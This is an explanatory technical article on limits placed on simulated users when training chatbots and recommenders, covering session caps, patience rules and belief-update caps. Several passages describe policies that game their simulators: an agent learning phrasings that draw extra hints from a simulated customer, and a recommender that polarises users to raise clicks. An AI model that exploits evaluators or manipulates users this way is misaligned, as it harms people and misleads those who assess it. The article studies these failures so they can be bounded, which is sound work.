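# Behavioural plausibility bounds on simulated users: limits on engagement and belief change

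## Simulated users and the policies trained on them

A simulated user, or user model, is a program that stands in for a person, responding to what a system shows or writes with a click, a reply, a rating or a changed belief. Developers of chatbots and of recommender systems (programs that choose which videos, articles or products to show) use simulated users to train and test their systems before, or instead of, putting them in front of people. A behavioural plausibility bound is a limit on what the simulated user may do, based on evidence about how people behave, such as how long they keep scrolling, how much they can take in and how fast they change their minds. These limits are needed because a system that trains long enough against a simulated user may learn to score well by drawing responses no person would give.

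Developers simulate users mainly because training can require more conversations than they could practically collect from people. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *LOGIGEN*, trained customer-service agents for 1,000 steps, with 64 tasks per step and 8 attempts at each task, or about half a million conversations. By comparison, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, recruited 451 people and collected 495 conversations, three for each of 165 tasks. Simulation also spares real people from a half-trained system's rudeness and mistakes, and it lets a developer test two versions of a system with the same user, a repetition that real customers would not tolerate.

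Early simulators followed hand-written rules and were too rigid (Ramos, 2026). Recent ones give a large language model a description of a person and have it act as that person. In *Autonomous Information Seeking*, Lin, Deldjoo and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on recommenders that use language-model agents. They found that the share of papers in which the agent plays the user rose from 13.3% in 2024 to 24.7% in 2025, while the number of papers roughly tripled.

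### The training loop

The *state* is what the system has on record at a given moment. In a news app, this might be the last twenty articles it showed and which ones the user clicked. The *policy* is the rule, usually learned, that uses the state to choose what to show or say next, and each choice is an *action*. The user model then returns a response, which in the news app is a click or no click. A *reward* function turns the response into a number, perhaps 1 for a click and 0 otherwise. The record, with the new article added, becomes the next state, and the cycle repeats until the *episode* ends, either after a fixed number of articles or when the simulated user leaves. For a chatbot, the state is the conversation so far, the action is the next message, and the reward often arrives only at the end.

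Reinforcement learning improves a policy by trial and error in this loop. The developer runs many episodes, and the learning algorithm makes the choices that preceded high totals more likely. If $r_t$ is the reward at turn $t$ and an episode has $H$ turns, a policy $\pi$ has the expected return

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} r_t\right]$$

and training searches for the $\pi$ with the highest $J$. The developer cares about $J_{real}$, the return with real people. The loop computes $J_{sim}$, the return with the user model, and the search raises that.

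Most user models have two parts, even if a single language model covers both. A response rule gives the probability of each click or reply, and an update rule changes the user's hidden condition (interest, fatigue, mood, opinion) from one turn to the next. The system's record does not contain this condition. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) gives the example of two students who have clicked on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. Their records are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to open an article on federal politics.

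### How optimisation finds the errors

Every user model has errors. These are tolerable in a rough forecast, because errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but they stop cancelling when a policy is optimised against the model. Training steers the policy away from cases where the model understates a person's willingness to click or agree, which yield little reward, and towards cases where the model overstates it, which yield more. *User simulators bridge RL with real-world interaction*, an undated research post, gives an extreme case: if some adversarial message coerces the simulated user into cooperating, reinforcement learning at sufficient scale will discover the message, whether or not it would work on a human.

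*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026) measures how much a policy's results in a learned simulator can differ from its results under physics. The simulators were trained on 10,000 recorded rows of a robot walking, none of which included a fall, and they predicted held-out recordings accurately. Policies trained in them fell in at most 0.2% of 512 simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes under physics. The policies had moved into situations 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recordings than a reference policy did, and the simulators had no recorded falls to learn from. A log of satisfied customers has the same gap in its data, since it contains few examples of people closing the app in frustration.

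How much harm can such errors do? Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, prove an upper limit. Let $\delta_i$ measure how far the simulated user's next response differs from the real user's at turn $i$ (the summed difference between the two probability distributions), and let $R_{max}$ be the largest reward possible in one turn. The return with real people and the return in simulation then differ, in either direction, by no more than

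$$R_{max}\left[H\delta_0 + (H-1)\delta_1 + \dots + 2\delta_{H-2} + \delta_{H-1}\right]$$

An error at an early turn counts for more because it affects every later turn. If $\delta$ is the same throughout, the sum is $\delta H(H+1)/2$, which is 55δ for ten turns and 210δ for twenty, so doubling the length of the conversation nearly quadruples the limit. The limit is loose. When δ is 0.1, meaning that only 5% of the probability is on the wrong responses, the twenty-turn figure already exceeds the highest return any policy could earn. The definition of $\delta_i$ is more useful than the arithmetic because it shows that the error depends on the policy. Wang and colleagues average $\delta_i$ over the histories that the policy produces with real users, so a simulator can be accurate for the old policy whose logs it learned from and badly wrong for the new one.

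Today's language-model users mostly err in ways that favour the policy. Zhou and colleagues compared 31 of them with human participants and found the models too cooperative. They volunteer all their information at the start, and they quietly change course when the agent makes a mistake, whereas people push back. This creates an "easy mode" in which agents succeed more often than they do with humans. The best model scored 76.0 on a 100-point index of resemblance to human users, compared with 92.7 for people measured against one another. *UserProxyBench* (2026) tested a single agent with different simulated users and found that its mean reward ranged from .644 to .796. The most common fault in those simulated users, disclosing information too early, changed the agent's pass rate by only about 4 percentage points, so a developer watching the reward would hardly notice it.

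### Two results with the same score

Suppose a chatbot that sells subscriptions does well in simulation because simulated customers say yes after the third flattering message. This response is a simulator artefact if only the language model playing the customer would give it, and a genuine susceptibility if some real people would too. In the second case, training has found a tactic that works on them.

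A policy earns the same score whether it exploits an artefact of the simulator or a real susceptibility in users. After release, a policy that exploits an artefact fails to make sales, while one that exploits a susceptibility makes them at the customers' expense. The usual remedy, a more realistic simulator, helps only with artefacts. It may make the exploitation of a susceptibility worse, because the policy then trains on an accurate copy of the weakness. Telling the two apart requires evidence from outside the simulator, such as a trial with people or with a user model from another source.

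### An artefact: the predictable customer

Zeng and colleagues tested a second user model, and their result looks very much like an artefact. In their tasks, a simulated customer wants something like an exchange or a new booking, and the agent talks to the customer and edits a database. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches a target exactly. Nobody grades the conversation, so the customer is the only part of the set-up that the agent can influence by what it says.

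Zeng and colleagues trained two agents, each with a customer played by the language model DeepSeek-V3.2 at a different temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choice is. At 0.1 the customer phrased things almost the same way every time, while at 1.0 its phrasing varied. The agent trained with the 0.1 customer earned higher training reward and reached it sooner.

They then ran both agents on τ²-Bench, a public set of customer-service tasks, with OpenAI's GPT-4.1 as the customer. On the retail tasks, the agent from the 0.1 condition improved until around training step 600 to 700 and then declined sharply, although its training reward stayed high. The agent from the 1.0 condition, which had a lower training reward, held steady or improved and eventually overtook it. The decline did not appear when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customer, as it had in training. The 0.1 agent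 had therefore come to depend on that particular simulated customer rather than become worse at the tasks in general.

Zeng and colleagues give the scores as curves, so the size of the decline is approximate. They infer "hacking" from the shape of those curves, and suggest that the agent learned phrasings that draw extra hints out of the customer. GPT-4.1 is also not a person. In *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough*, Yu, Tomlin and colleagues (2026) report that policies trained against a single language model transfer poorly to both real users and unseen simulators. They attribute this to the narrow range of replies such a model gives.

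Training with a bad user model can leave a system worse than it was before training. Wang and colleagues scored a small language model on collaborative document editing by the overlap between its final text and a target text. It scored 32.2 before training, 26.1 after training with an off-the-shelf simulated user, and 34.6 after training with a simulated user fitted to recorded conversations. A larger language model had produced those conversations, so the improvement does not show that the fitted user resembles people. In mathematics tutoring, however, training with the same off-the-shelf user raised accuracy from 82.3% to 89.3%.

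### A susceptibility: user tampering

The standard example of manipulation is an experiment that Kasirzadeh and Evans circulated in 2021, before language models became the usual simulated users. Their simulated user consists of three click probabilities, one each for left-wing, centrist and right-wing articles. A "strong left" user starts at 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and a "centrist" at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.2. The recommender shows 30 articles in an episode and receives a reward of 1 for each click. Its only inputs are how many articles of each kind it has shown and how many the user clicked.

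Kasirzadeh and Evans also added one rule for how opinions change. When a left-wing user sees a right-wing article, the simulation multiplies the user's probability of clicking on left-wing articles by a random factor $p$ whose average is above 1, so the probability rises on average. The reverse applies to right-wing users, and there is no such rule for centrists. Kasirzadeh and Evans took the direction of the effect from research which found that exposure to opposing views on social media can increase polarisation, and they call their version a great simplification.

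They trained the recommender with a form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state. With left-wing users, the learned policy shows mainly centrist and left-wing articles for about the first quarter of the episode, which allows it to identify the type of user. In the second quarter it shows mostly right-wing articles, which these users seldom click. For the remaining half it shows left-wing articles to users who have become more partisan. The policy does the reverse with right-wing users, and it shows centrists the kind of articles they liked at the start. The same pattern appeared with four kinds of user that were not used in training.

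A simple calculation shows how this strategy increases total clicks. Suppose $p$ is 1.1, a value chosen only for illustration. Each right-wing article shown to the strong-left user loses 0.3 expected clicks, because the user clicks on it with probability 0.1, compared with 0.4 for a left-wing article. Showing seven of them loses 2.1 expected clicks but raises the probability of a left-wing click from 0.4 to 0.75, the highest value the simulation allows. Fifteen left-wing articles then bring in 11.25 expected clicks instead of 6. If $p$ is 1, the seven articles still lose 2.1 expected clicks but don't raise the probability of later clicks, so a competent learner would not show them.

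So the result depends on the assumed rule and on what the rule leaves out. These users cannot get annoyed and leave, and their opinions never drift back. The experiment does show that if people respond this way, an ordinary learning algorithm will exploit it even if no one designed it to. I think that is worth knowing, but whether people do respond this way, and how strongly, has to be studied in people.

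Kasirzadeh and Evans also ran a cruder baseline recommender, which picks articles at random for the first third of the episode and then shows whichever source has drawn the most clicks per article. It earned a similar total, so manipulation brought little extra reward, yet the learner converged on it in every retraining. The baseline also polarises the user by accident, since about a third of its ten random picks come from the opposing side.

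The assumption in this experiment is an update rule written in one line, so a reader can at least find it. A language model that plays the user also has an update rule, but nobody wrote it down, and a developer can learn what it permits only by watching how a policy uses it.

### Plausibility bounds

Both experiments limited the interaction. Zeng and colleagues stopped training conversations at 50 turns to save computing. Kasirzadeh and Evans limited click probabilities to 0.75, a figure they call arbitrary, because a user who clicks on every agreeable article seemed unrealistic to them. A plausibility bound is a similar limit, but its value is based on behavioural evidence. When the user model's rules would take the simulated user past the bound, the simulation either stops the user there or penalises the policy for the excess.

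A session cap limits one continuous period of use, measured in minutes, turns or items. Someone watching videos in bed may continue for two hours but eventually falls asleep, so a simulated viewer still watching after thirty hours indicates a fault in the program. An attention budget is a limited amount of time or effort available within a session, and each item uses up some of it. A commuter who reads one long article for most of a train journey has little attention left for the next, though a short break may restore some.

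An update cap limits how far a belief or preference can move per message, item or session. A person who has voted for the same party for twenty years does not change sides over one headline, and a policy should not gain reward from a simulated user who does. In the tampering experiment, the cap would limit how much one opposing article could raise the probability of a partisan click.

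## Hard and soft bounds on a user model

A developer can enforce a limit on a simulated viewer, such as two hours for one sitting of videos, with a hard or a soft bound. A hard bound makes a longer sitting impossible, while a soft bound allows it but penalises the policy for the extra time.

Let $\tau$ be one complete run of the simulation and $R(\tau)$ the total reward that the policy earns in it. Let $g(\tau)$ be the quantity to limit, such as minutes of viewing or the change in an opinion, and let $c$ be the limit. Under a hard bound, training maximises

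$$\mathbb{E}[R(\tau)] \quad \text{with } g(\tau) \le c \text{ in every run.}$$

Under a soft bound, $g$ can take any value, and training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R(\tau) - \lambda \max(g(\tau) - c,\ 0)\right].$$

The term $\max(g(\tau) - c, 0)$ is the excess over the limit, and $\lambda$ is the price of each unit of excess.

Suppose a policy earns 1 point for each minute watched and loses $\lambda$ points for each minute over a 120-minute limit. If $\lambda$ is 0.5, a three-hour sitting earns 180 points and loses 30, which leaves 150, more than the 120 from stopping at the limit. If $\lambda$ is 2, the same sitting leaves only 60 points, so the policy does better to stop at 120 minutes. The two sittings score the same when $\lambda = 1$, the reward for one more minute. More generally, if an extra unit of $g$ never adds more than $b$ to the reward, any $\lambda$ above $b$ means that a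 deliberate overrun lowers the policy's total.

A policy can also exceed the limit by accident, because it does not fully control how long a simulated viewer stays. Suppose a new tactic raises the average reward by 5 points but makes one run in a hundred overshoot the limit by 180 minutes. The average penalty is $1.8\lambda$, so the tactic raises the net reward when $\lambda$ is 2 but lowers it when $\lambda$ is 3. A hard bound rules out the overrun however rare it is. As $\lambda$ grows, the rate of overruns worth accepting falls towards zero, and the soft bound approaches the hard one.

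The policy also learns differently under hard and soft bounds. If a hard bound records a 200-minute sitting as 120 minutes, both lengths earn the same reward, so the policy has no incentive to change how far it pushes the viewer past the limit. Under a soft bound with $\lambda$ above 1, 200 minutes score worse than 150 and 150 worse than 120, so trial and error leads the policy back towards the limit. A very large $\lambda$ undermines this advantage. At $\lambda = 1{,}000$, a one-hour overrun loses 60,000 points, while an ordinary run earns about 100. A few such overruns can swamp the rest of the training signal or lead the policy to keep every session far shorter than the limit.

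Some soft bounds subtract a fixed penalty for any violation. Sharma, Formento and Lomuscio (2026) use one in *Intent-Preserving Adversarial User Simulation for Multi-Turn Agent Evaluation*, where they optimise the simulated customer rather than the agent, searching for instructions that make a customer-service agent fail. The bound keeps the customer believable and its goal unchanged. The customer's score is minus the fraction of sub-tasks that the agent completes, minus a further 5 if the conversation is invalid. Every invalid conversation therefore scores −5 or lower, which is below the minimum of −1 for a valid one.

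The search compares averages, though, so instructions that gain 1 point by cutting the agent's success from 100% to zero would still have a net gain with almost a fifth of their conversations invalid. The fixed penalty is also the same whether a conversation narrowly fails the validity checks or makes no sense at all. Sharma and colleagues partly compensate for this by showing which checks failed to the language model that rewrites the instructions.

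### Limiting a single response

The narrowest bound applies to a single response. For example, Kasirzadeh and Evans limited click probabilities to 0.75. This leaves total clicks unbounded, since the maximum expected total grows with the number of articles, from 22.5 clicks for 30 articles to 225 for 300.

When a language model plays the user, the limit is often on what the user reveals. In *SimRec* (2026), a recommender learns to search, ask questions and recommend. The simulated user says whether each recommended item fits and what it lacks. It never names the target item, even in response to a clever question, because the simulator is given a description of the user's current need but not the target item.

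*Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) uses a fixed program to select what the simulated user may disclose. The language model identifies which requirement a question is about and puts the selected information into words. A persuasive agent can therefore change the wording of an answer but not the rules for disclosure. These rules limit what the user says, so a developer needs a separate bound on how many questions the user will put up with.

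A response scale also sets a limit, though a weak one. In *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) train a recommender on a simulated user's ratings of its suggestions. The ratings run from 1 to 5, so no suggestion can earn more than 5, but the scale doesn't stop the simulated user from giving everything a 5, which few real reviewers do.

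### Ending the session

A simulation can instead stop the interaction once the user runs out of patience. Zhang and colleagues give each simulated user a patience budget, normally 10 points, which they scale up or down for different personalities. A clarifying question uses 2 points and a rejected proposal uses 4, while looking things up without bothering the user uses none. When too few points remain for another question, the agent has to act on what it knows.

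They contrast this with the soft bound in earlier benchmarks that let the agent ask freely but deduct from its score. In their comparison, none of 16 earlier benchmarks made patience limit the interaction itself. They justify how much patience each action uses by the design of the test, such as discouraging agents from guessing too soon, so the budget is a hard bound with little behavioural evidence behind its numbers.

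Ending a session works as a penalty too, since the policy loses whatever it could still have earned. If each article earns one click, the policy loses 20 clicks when a reader leaves after 10 of 30 articles, but only one when the reader leaves after 29. The penalty is therefore small near the end of an episode. The limit also doesn't restrict what happens before the user leaves, and when a session is likely to be short, a policy can gain by using its strongest tactics first. A limit on one session doesn't restrict the next either, so a viewer who must stop after two hours may return ten minutes later.

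### Discarding users and runs

A bound can exclude an entire simulated user. *Sim2Rec* (2023) trained a policy to choose bonuses for drivers on a ride-hailing platform, using a simulator learned from their records. If a simulated driver worked more when the bonus shrank, the policy could exploit this error by cutting the bonus, which would save money and increase work. *Sim2Rec* checks how each simulated driver responds as the bonus rises and removes every driver whose response has a zero or negative slope.

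This rule assumes only that a larger bonus brings more work, so it needs no precise estimate of how people respond to money. It sets no limit on the size of the response. A simulated driver who doubles their hours for a slightly larger bonus passes the filter, and an optimised policy will exploit such drivers. The rule may also remove realistic drivers, such as those who stop once they have earned enough for the day and so finish sooner when the pay is better. *Sim2Rec* tests removing this filter only together with a second filter on the policy's actions, so the result does not isolate the effect of discarding drivers.

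Other developers discard finished runs. Sharma and colleagues do this when they score an agent, reusing their validity test as a hard bound. They throw out invalid conversations and retry each task, at most 15 times, until they have five valid ones. With Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash as the agent on retail tasks, the optimised customer cut the estimated chance of four successes in four attempts from 32% to 10%, and that figure counts only valid conversations.

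Between 90% and 100% of the optimised customer's conversations were valid at the first attempt, depending on the agent and the tasks. For a hand-written "emotional" customer on the retail tasks, the share was as low as 46%, so the scores for that customer come from a heavily filtered sample.

Such a filter depends on the accuracy of its judges, which here are language models. Sharma and colleagues compared them with two people on 100 conversations. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, the judge's final verdicts scored 0.68 with one person and 0.84 with the other, and the two people scored 0.84 with each other. The judge agreed least with them on whether the customer had supplied all the necessary information (0.34 and 0.74), because it rejected conversations that the people accepted.

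Discarding finished runs can also distort what a policy learns. *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) points out that a real user's next message depends only on the conversation so far, whereas a simulator steered by how the conversation will turn out uses information from the future. Selecting runs after they end can have a similar effect. Suppose one policy sells to 40 of 100 simulated customers. A ruder policy also sells to 40, but it provokes 30 of the others into outbursts that the developer considers implausible and deletes. Its success rate among the remaining 70 is 57%, although it has made no more sales. A learning algorithm that compares each run with the average of the remaining runs will favour the ruder policy. If the developer counts the deleted runs as failures instead, both policies score 40%.

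### Restraining the policy

The bounds so far constrain the simulated user. A developer can instead limit what the policy does to the user. The best-known early example is *Virtual-Taobao* (Shi, Yu and colleagues, 2018), which built a simulator of Alibaba's shopping site from customer records. The policy is the site's search engine. Its action is a list of numbers that determines how it ranks products, and its reward is 1 when the customer buys something and 0 otherwise.

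Shi and colleagues noticed that the simulator resembled the real site more closely when the new policy was similar to the old one, and that a powerful learning algorithm could do well in the simulator and poorly outside it. They would have liked to penalise distance from the old policy, but in practice a developer may not have that policy to compare with. They did have its recorded actions, most of which were small. So they replaced the reward $r$ for action $a$ in state $s$ with

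$$r'(s,a) = \frac{r(s,a)}{1 + \rho \max(\lVert a \rVert - \mu,\ 0)}$$

where $\lVert a \rVert$ is the norm, or overall size, of the action (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers), $\mu$ is the threshold and $\rho$ sets the strength of the penalty. They call this the action norm constraint, and in their experiments $\rho$ is 1 and $\mu$ is 0.01.

With these settings, a sale earns the full point after an action of size 0.01 and half a point after one of size 1.01. *Interactive Search Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Gu and colleagues, 2020) describes the action as 27 numbers between −1 and 1, so its size could reach about 5.2, at which a sale earns 0.16. Because the formula divides the reward, a sale always earns a positive amount, and an extreme action that produces no sale isn't penalised. A penalty subtracted from the reward would apply whether or not there was a sale.

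The threshold comes from logged data on the search engine's actions rather than on customers' behaviour. Shi and colleagues had run a random ranking policy on part of the real site and collected about 400 million records. They chose $\mu$ to reflect the size of "most historical actions", but did not report what share of actions fall below 0.01. A different random policy could have produced a different threshold, even with the same customers.

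They then trained one policy with the constraint and one without, and ran both on the real site. The constrained policy always did better in both the value and the number of goods sold, but they show the size of the gain only in a graph. In a separate comparison, shoppers bought something on 10.1% of the result pages from a policy trained in the simulator, compared with 9.6% and 9.8% for two policies that learned directly from the records. That comparison supports the simulator as a whole but provides little evidence about the constraint.

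The action norm constraint limits the policy but not the simulated customer. A simulated shopper could buy on every page in response to a small action, and the formula would still count the full reward. The method helps when the simulator's worst errors occur on actions far from the recorded ones, which is a reasonable guess for a simulator learned from those records. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a policy that stays close to the old one cannot improve on it by much.

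*Sim2Rec* uses a stricter version as the second of its two filters. If the policy chooses an action outside the range recorded for a driver over 14 days, the episode ends with the minimum reward. A bonus within one driver's range may therefore be out of bounds for another. *Sim2Rec* also penalises the policy where the simulator's predictions are uncertain, and it limits simulated runs to five steps so that errors have less time to build up.

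Developers still restrain policies in this way. Li and colleagues subtract a penalty that grows as their recommender's choices diverge from those of a reference policy. Their training algorithm also uses clipping, which limits how much the policy gains from changing its choices in one update but does not limit the simulated user's responses. The trained recommender scored higher over ten simulated turns than the alternatives they compared it with, but the scores came from the same simulator, and they did not test it with live users.

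### Training the simulator to behave

Some recent work tries to make the user model plausible through training, without an explicit limit. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural* (2026), the simulator earns a reward of

$$r_{quality} \times (r_{coverage} + r_{naturalness} + r_{termination})$$

for each conversation. The coverage term measures how fully the simulated user pursues its task. For naturalness, a classifier estimates how likely it is that the user's messages came from a real person. The termination term rewards ending the conversation once the user has everything it came for, and it is zero if the user never ends it. A simulated user who never hangs up can still collect the other two terms, so the pressure to leave is soft.

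*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) similarly rewards a simulator for replies that are hard to tell from a real user's. A simulator trained in either way could learn to fool the classifier without becoming more like a person. Even if it doesn't, neither method corrects the simulator after training. If a new policy later steers the conversation into situations the simulator never saw in training, no rule stops the simulated user from agreeing to everything. The more varied customer that Zeng and colleagues used against simulator hacking also lacks such a rule. Variety makes a weakness harder to exploit but doesn't limit how much the policy can gain from it.

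### What people do and what products should allow

A plausibility bound describes how people behave, whereas a protective limit states how much of something a product should expose them to, regardless of what they would do without the limit. For example, a 2021 rule from China's National Press and Publication Administration lets game companies serve children under 18 only between 8 and 9 p.m. on Fridays, weekends and public holidays. The regulator set such a tight limit because many children would otherwise play for much longer.

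One hour would therefore be a poor session cap for a simulated teenager in a country without such a rule. It would hide how a game affects players in their second and third hours, so a policy that kept them up until two in the morning would look harmless in testing. Inside China, a session cap taken from the logs of children's accounts would largely reflect the legal limit.

A protective limit belongs to the product, and a simulation can include it there. For example, a game might lock at nine while the simulated child still wants to play. The developer can then see how the policy responds to the lock, perhaps by offering the best rewards at 8:55 or sending a reminder the following Friday. If the limit were part of the user model, the child would lose interest at nine and the developer would not see these responses.

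A plausibility bound offers little defence against harmful behaviour that is realistic. Li and colleagues acknowledge that developers could use simulated rewards to optimise for addiction. Some people really do watch videos until dawn, so an accurate simulator has to allow it. Preventing the harm takes a protective limit, such as a lock in the product or a reward term that penalises the policy for changing people's preferences.

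## Session caps and attention budgets

Before setting a session cap, a developer has to decide when one session ends and the next begins. In *KuaiSim*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built a simulator from the logs of Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video app, and counted everything from opening the app to leaving it as one session. They also ran the simulator on MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings. That dataset has no app to open or close, so they counted all the ratings one person gave in a day as one session.

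The two definitions produce very different numbers. The Kuaishou data contain 1,436,609 interactions in 246,738 sessions, an average of 5.8 per session. MovieLens has 1,000,208 ratings in 16,629 sessions, an average of 60. MovieLens users could rate in one evening films they had seen over many years, so this average does not show how many films they watched in a day. The Kuaishou average may be too low, since the dataset covers only 7,551 videos and people probably watched others in between.

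Many logs don't record when a person left, so analysts end a session after a period of inactivity, often 30 minutes. Suppose someone watches videos for 20 minutes, cooks for 40 minutes and then watches for another 25. Under a 30-minute rule, this counts as two sessions, of 20 and 25 minutes. Under a one-hour rule, it counts as a single session of 85 minutes, including the cooking. A session cap based on this evening could therefore be 25 minutes or 85, depending on the rule.

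### Reading a cap off the distribution

Most sessions are short and a few are very long. In 1998 Bernardo Huberman and colleagues proposed a model, now known as the law of surfing, of how many pages people visit on a website. They assumed that a visitor continues as long as the current page is valuable enough, and that this value drifts randomly from page to page. The model predicts many short visits and a long tail of very long ones, which fitted their measurements. In 2010 Chao Liu, Ryen White and Susan Dumais found a related pattern in the time people spend on a single page. The longer people have stayed, the less likely they are to leave in the next moment. Both studies are about web pages, and a feed that plays the next video without a click may produce a different pattern.

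A developer can turn such a distribution into a cap by choosing a percentile. A cap at the 99th percentile is the shortest length that at least 99% of recorded sessions do not exceed. In the simplest case, a viewer has the same probability $p$ of leaving after every item. The average session then has $1/p$ items, and the share of sessions longer than $c$ items is $(1-p)^c$. For a percentile $q$, written as a fraction, the cap is

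$$c = \frac{\ln(1-q)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

rounded up to a whole item. If $p$ is 0.05, the average session has 20 items and the 99th percentile is 90.

The average alone does not determine the cap, because two groups of viewers can have the same average and very different tails. In the second group below, 90% of sessions come from casual viewers who average 10 items, and 10% come from heavy viewers who average 110. The figures are invented for illustration.

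| Sessions (average 20 items in both groups) | 95th percentile | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| All viewers alike | 59 | 90 | 135 |
| Nine casual sessions for each heavy one | 77 | 253 | 505 |

A single cap of 253 items would suit the heavy viewers in the second group but do little to keep the casual ones realistic. A casual viewer exceeds even 90 items only about once in 13,000 sessions, yet the cap would let a policy hold that viewer for 253 items every time. The developer can reduce this problem by setting separate caps for different kinds of user, but each cap would then be based on fewer sessions, and estimating high percentiles takes a lot of data. With 10,000 recorded sessions, only ten lie above the 99.9th percentile, so a few phones left playing unattended could determine the cap.

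Browsing data from a large shopping platform give some indication of how quickly users leave real sessions. *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation* (2020) tested its method on sessions of 50 to 100 items, which averaged 57 items. Sessions spread evenly across that range would have averaged 75, so most users who reached 50 items left soon afterwards. The sample excludes sessions longer than 100 items, which matter most for setting a cap at a high percentile.

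The effect of a cap also depends on its unit. A cap of 50 items allows about 12 minutes of 15-second videos or two and a half hours of three-minute ones. A policy rewarded for viewing time could therefore respond to a cap on items by choosing longer videos. If the cap is in minutes and the reward counts clicks, the policy has an incentive to choose shorter videos.

### Patience and quit rules

A fixed cap applies equally to satisfied and bored viewers, so most simulators combine it with a rule that makes dissatisfied users leave earlier. In KuaiSim, each simulated viewer has a level of patience, which Zhao and colleagues call temper. It starts at the maximum session length and falls with every list of videos, faster when the list is less satisfying. The viewer leaves when temper drops to a threshold. They used logged data to train the part of the simulator that produces clicks and likes,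 but they describe the starting temper, the rate of decline and the threshold as adjustable settings.

Their printed algorithm reverses the rule. At each step it subtracts the immediate reward from the temper, so a viewer who enjoys the videos would leave sooner, and one who never responded to anything would never leave. This is probably a slip, because in the text they describe satisfied viewers as staying longer. In a simulator that copied the printed line, showing videos that viewers don't like would prolong sessions.

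In *Reinforcement Learning with Conformal Action Sets*, Si and Wei (2026) changed KuaiSim's leaving rule to compare two versions of their recommender with four others. Each round, the recommender offers a set of items. The viewer's patience falls by 2 points if no item draws a positive response and by a smaller amount if at least one does, for which Si and Wei tried 1 and 0.4. The session ends when less than 1 point remains.

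With the 0.4 setting on the MovieLens data, several of the recommenders reached the maximum of 48 rounds, so a looser limit would have made their sessions longer. A maximum of 48 implies that viewers started with about 20 points, since 47 successful rounds would leave 1.2 points and the 48th would leave 0.8. From the same start, sessions would last at most 20 rounds if each success used 1 point, and a recommender that failed every time would still get 10 rounds.

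Once several methods reach 48 rounds, session length no longer distinguishes them. Si and Wei therefore present their method's main benefit as showing a wider range of items while keeping session length competitive. On item range, the better of their two versions scored 3.17 to 5.21 times as high as the strongest alternative in the 0.4 setting on MovieLens.

The limit is easy to reach partly because a single positive response counts as success. If a viewer has a 20% chance of liking each item independently, a set of ten contains at least one item they like 89% of the time. With the 0.4 setting, however, a recommender that failed in one round out of ten would average about 35 rounds per session instead of 48. The rule doesn't model fatigue, so the 47th success uses up no more of the viewer's patience than the first.

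Other environments based on Kuaishou data fix the maximum session length directly. In *UOEP* (2024), a simulated user sees ten items per round, and the session stops after 20 rounds even if the user has patience left. A clicked item earns 1 point, an ignored one loses 0.2, and the reward for a round is the average over its items. The round limit therefore also caps the return at 20 points per session.

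*CIRS* (2022), a paper on recommenders that avoid boring people with similar content, limited sessions in one experiment to 30 rounds in KuaiEnv, an environment built on Kuaishou data, and 10 in Virtual-Taobao, a shopping simulator. The paper justified the limits by saying that users have "limited energy". That is a fair reason to set a limit, but it doesn't explain why the two environments need different ones.

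The limit did affect what the policies learned. In KuaiEnv, both versions of the recommender gave more satisfaction per round under the 30-round limit than in the preceding experiment. A likely explanation is that a policy can collect reward by prolonging the session or improving each round, and a tight limit leaves only the second option. If so, a developer who sets the limit too low will overestimate how much satisfaction per round the policy will give real users, whom it can keep for longer.

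A policy can also learn to avoid the conditions that make a simulated user quit. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) tested this in an environment that uses KuaiRand, a public dataset from Kuaishou. To imitate boredom, a hidden rule ended the session based on how much a new video's tags overlapped with those of earlier videos. An ordinary recommender earned an average return of 3.773. Adding a filter that blocked videos likely to trigger the exit raised the return to 6.736 when the filter used a rule inferred from the simulator's behaviour over the last five steps, and to 13.249 when the inferred rule covered the whole history. A filter with the true rule earned 15.653.

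Using the inferred rule, the policy therefore reached 85% of the score available with full knowledge of the exit condition. The policy learned to keep tags from overlapping in a simulator, which would give real viewers welcome variety only if they leave for the same reason as the simulated ones.

One alternative is to learn the exit rule from data. *Maximizing Cumulative User Engagement in Sequential Recommendation* used 15 days of records to predict, for any combination of user and item, the probability that the user would click and the probability that the user would quit. If item $i$ has quit probability $q_i$, the chance that the user is still browsing after $n$ items is

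$$(1-q_1)(1-q_2)\cdots(1-q_n).$$

A learned quit rule is based on behaviour, but it sets no maximum session length and is very sensitive to small errors. If the quit probability is 2% for every item, the average session has 50 items. If the policy finds items for which the model wrongly predicts 0.1%, the average rises to 1,000. That error is less than two percentage points and would hardly matter in a click prediction. The rule therefore still needs a session cap to limit the effect of such errors.

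*SARDINE* (Deffayet, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) instead fixes the length of every session, and bored users stay but stop clicking. If too many of a user's recent clicks were on the same topic, the simulator sets all of that user's interests to zero for several steps and then restores them, which Deffayet and colleagues call "churn-and-return" boredom. A policy therefore can't gain by prolonging the session, and it loses clicks if it bores the user.

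This makes SARDINE suitable for testing whether a policy can plan around boredom, but not for estimating how long people will stay. Deffayet and colleagues say that they did not aim to build a realistic model of the human mind and that good results in a simulator do not guarantee good results with live users.

### Shorter gaps between sessions

A session cap limits how long each visit lasts but not how often visits happen, so a policy can still raise total use by bringing people back sooner. Suppose a viewer returns on any given day with probability 0.25, so that the average gap between visits is four days, and every visit lasts the maximum of 30 minutes. The viewer then averages 7.5 visits in a 30-day month, or 3.75 hours of viewing. If a new policy raises the daily probability to 0.5, the average gap falls to two days and monthly viewing doubles to 7.5 hours, even though each visit still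 lasts 30 minutes.

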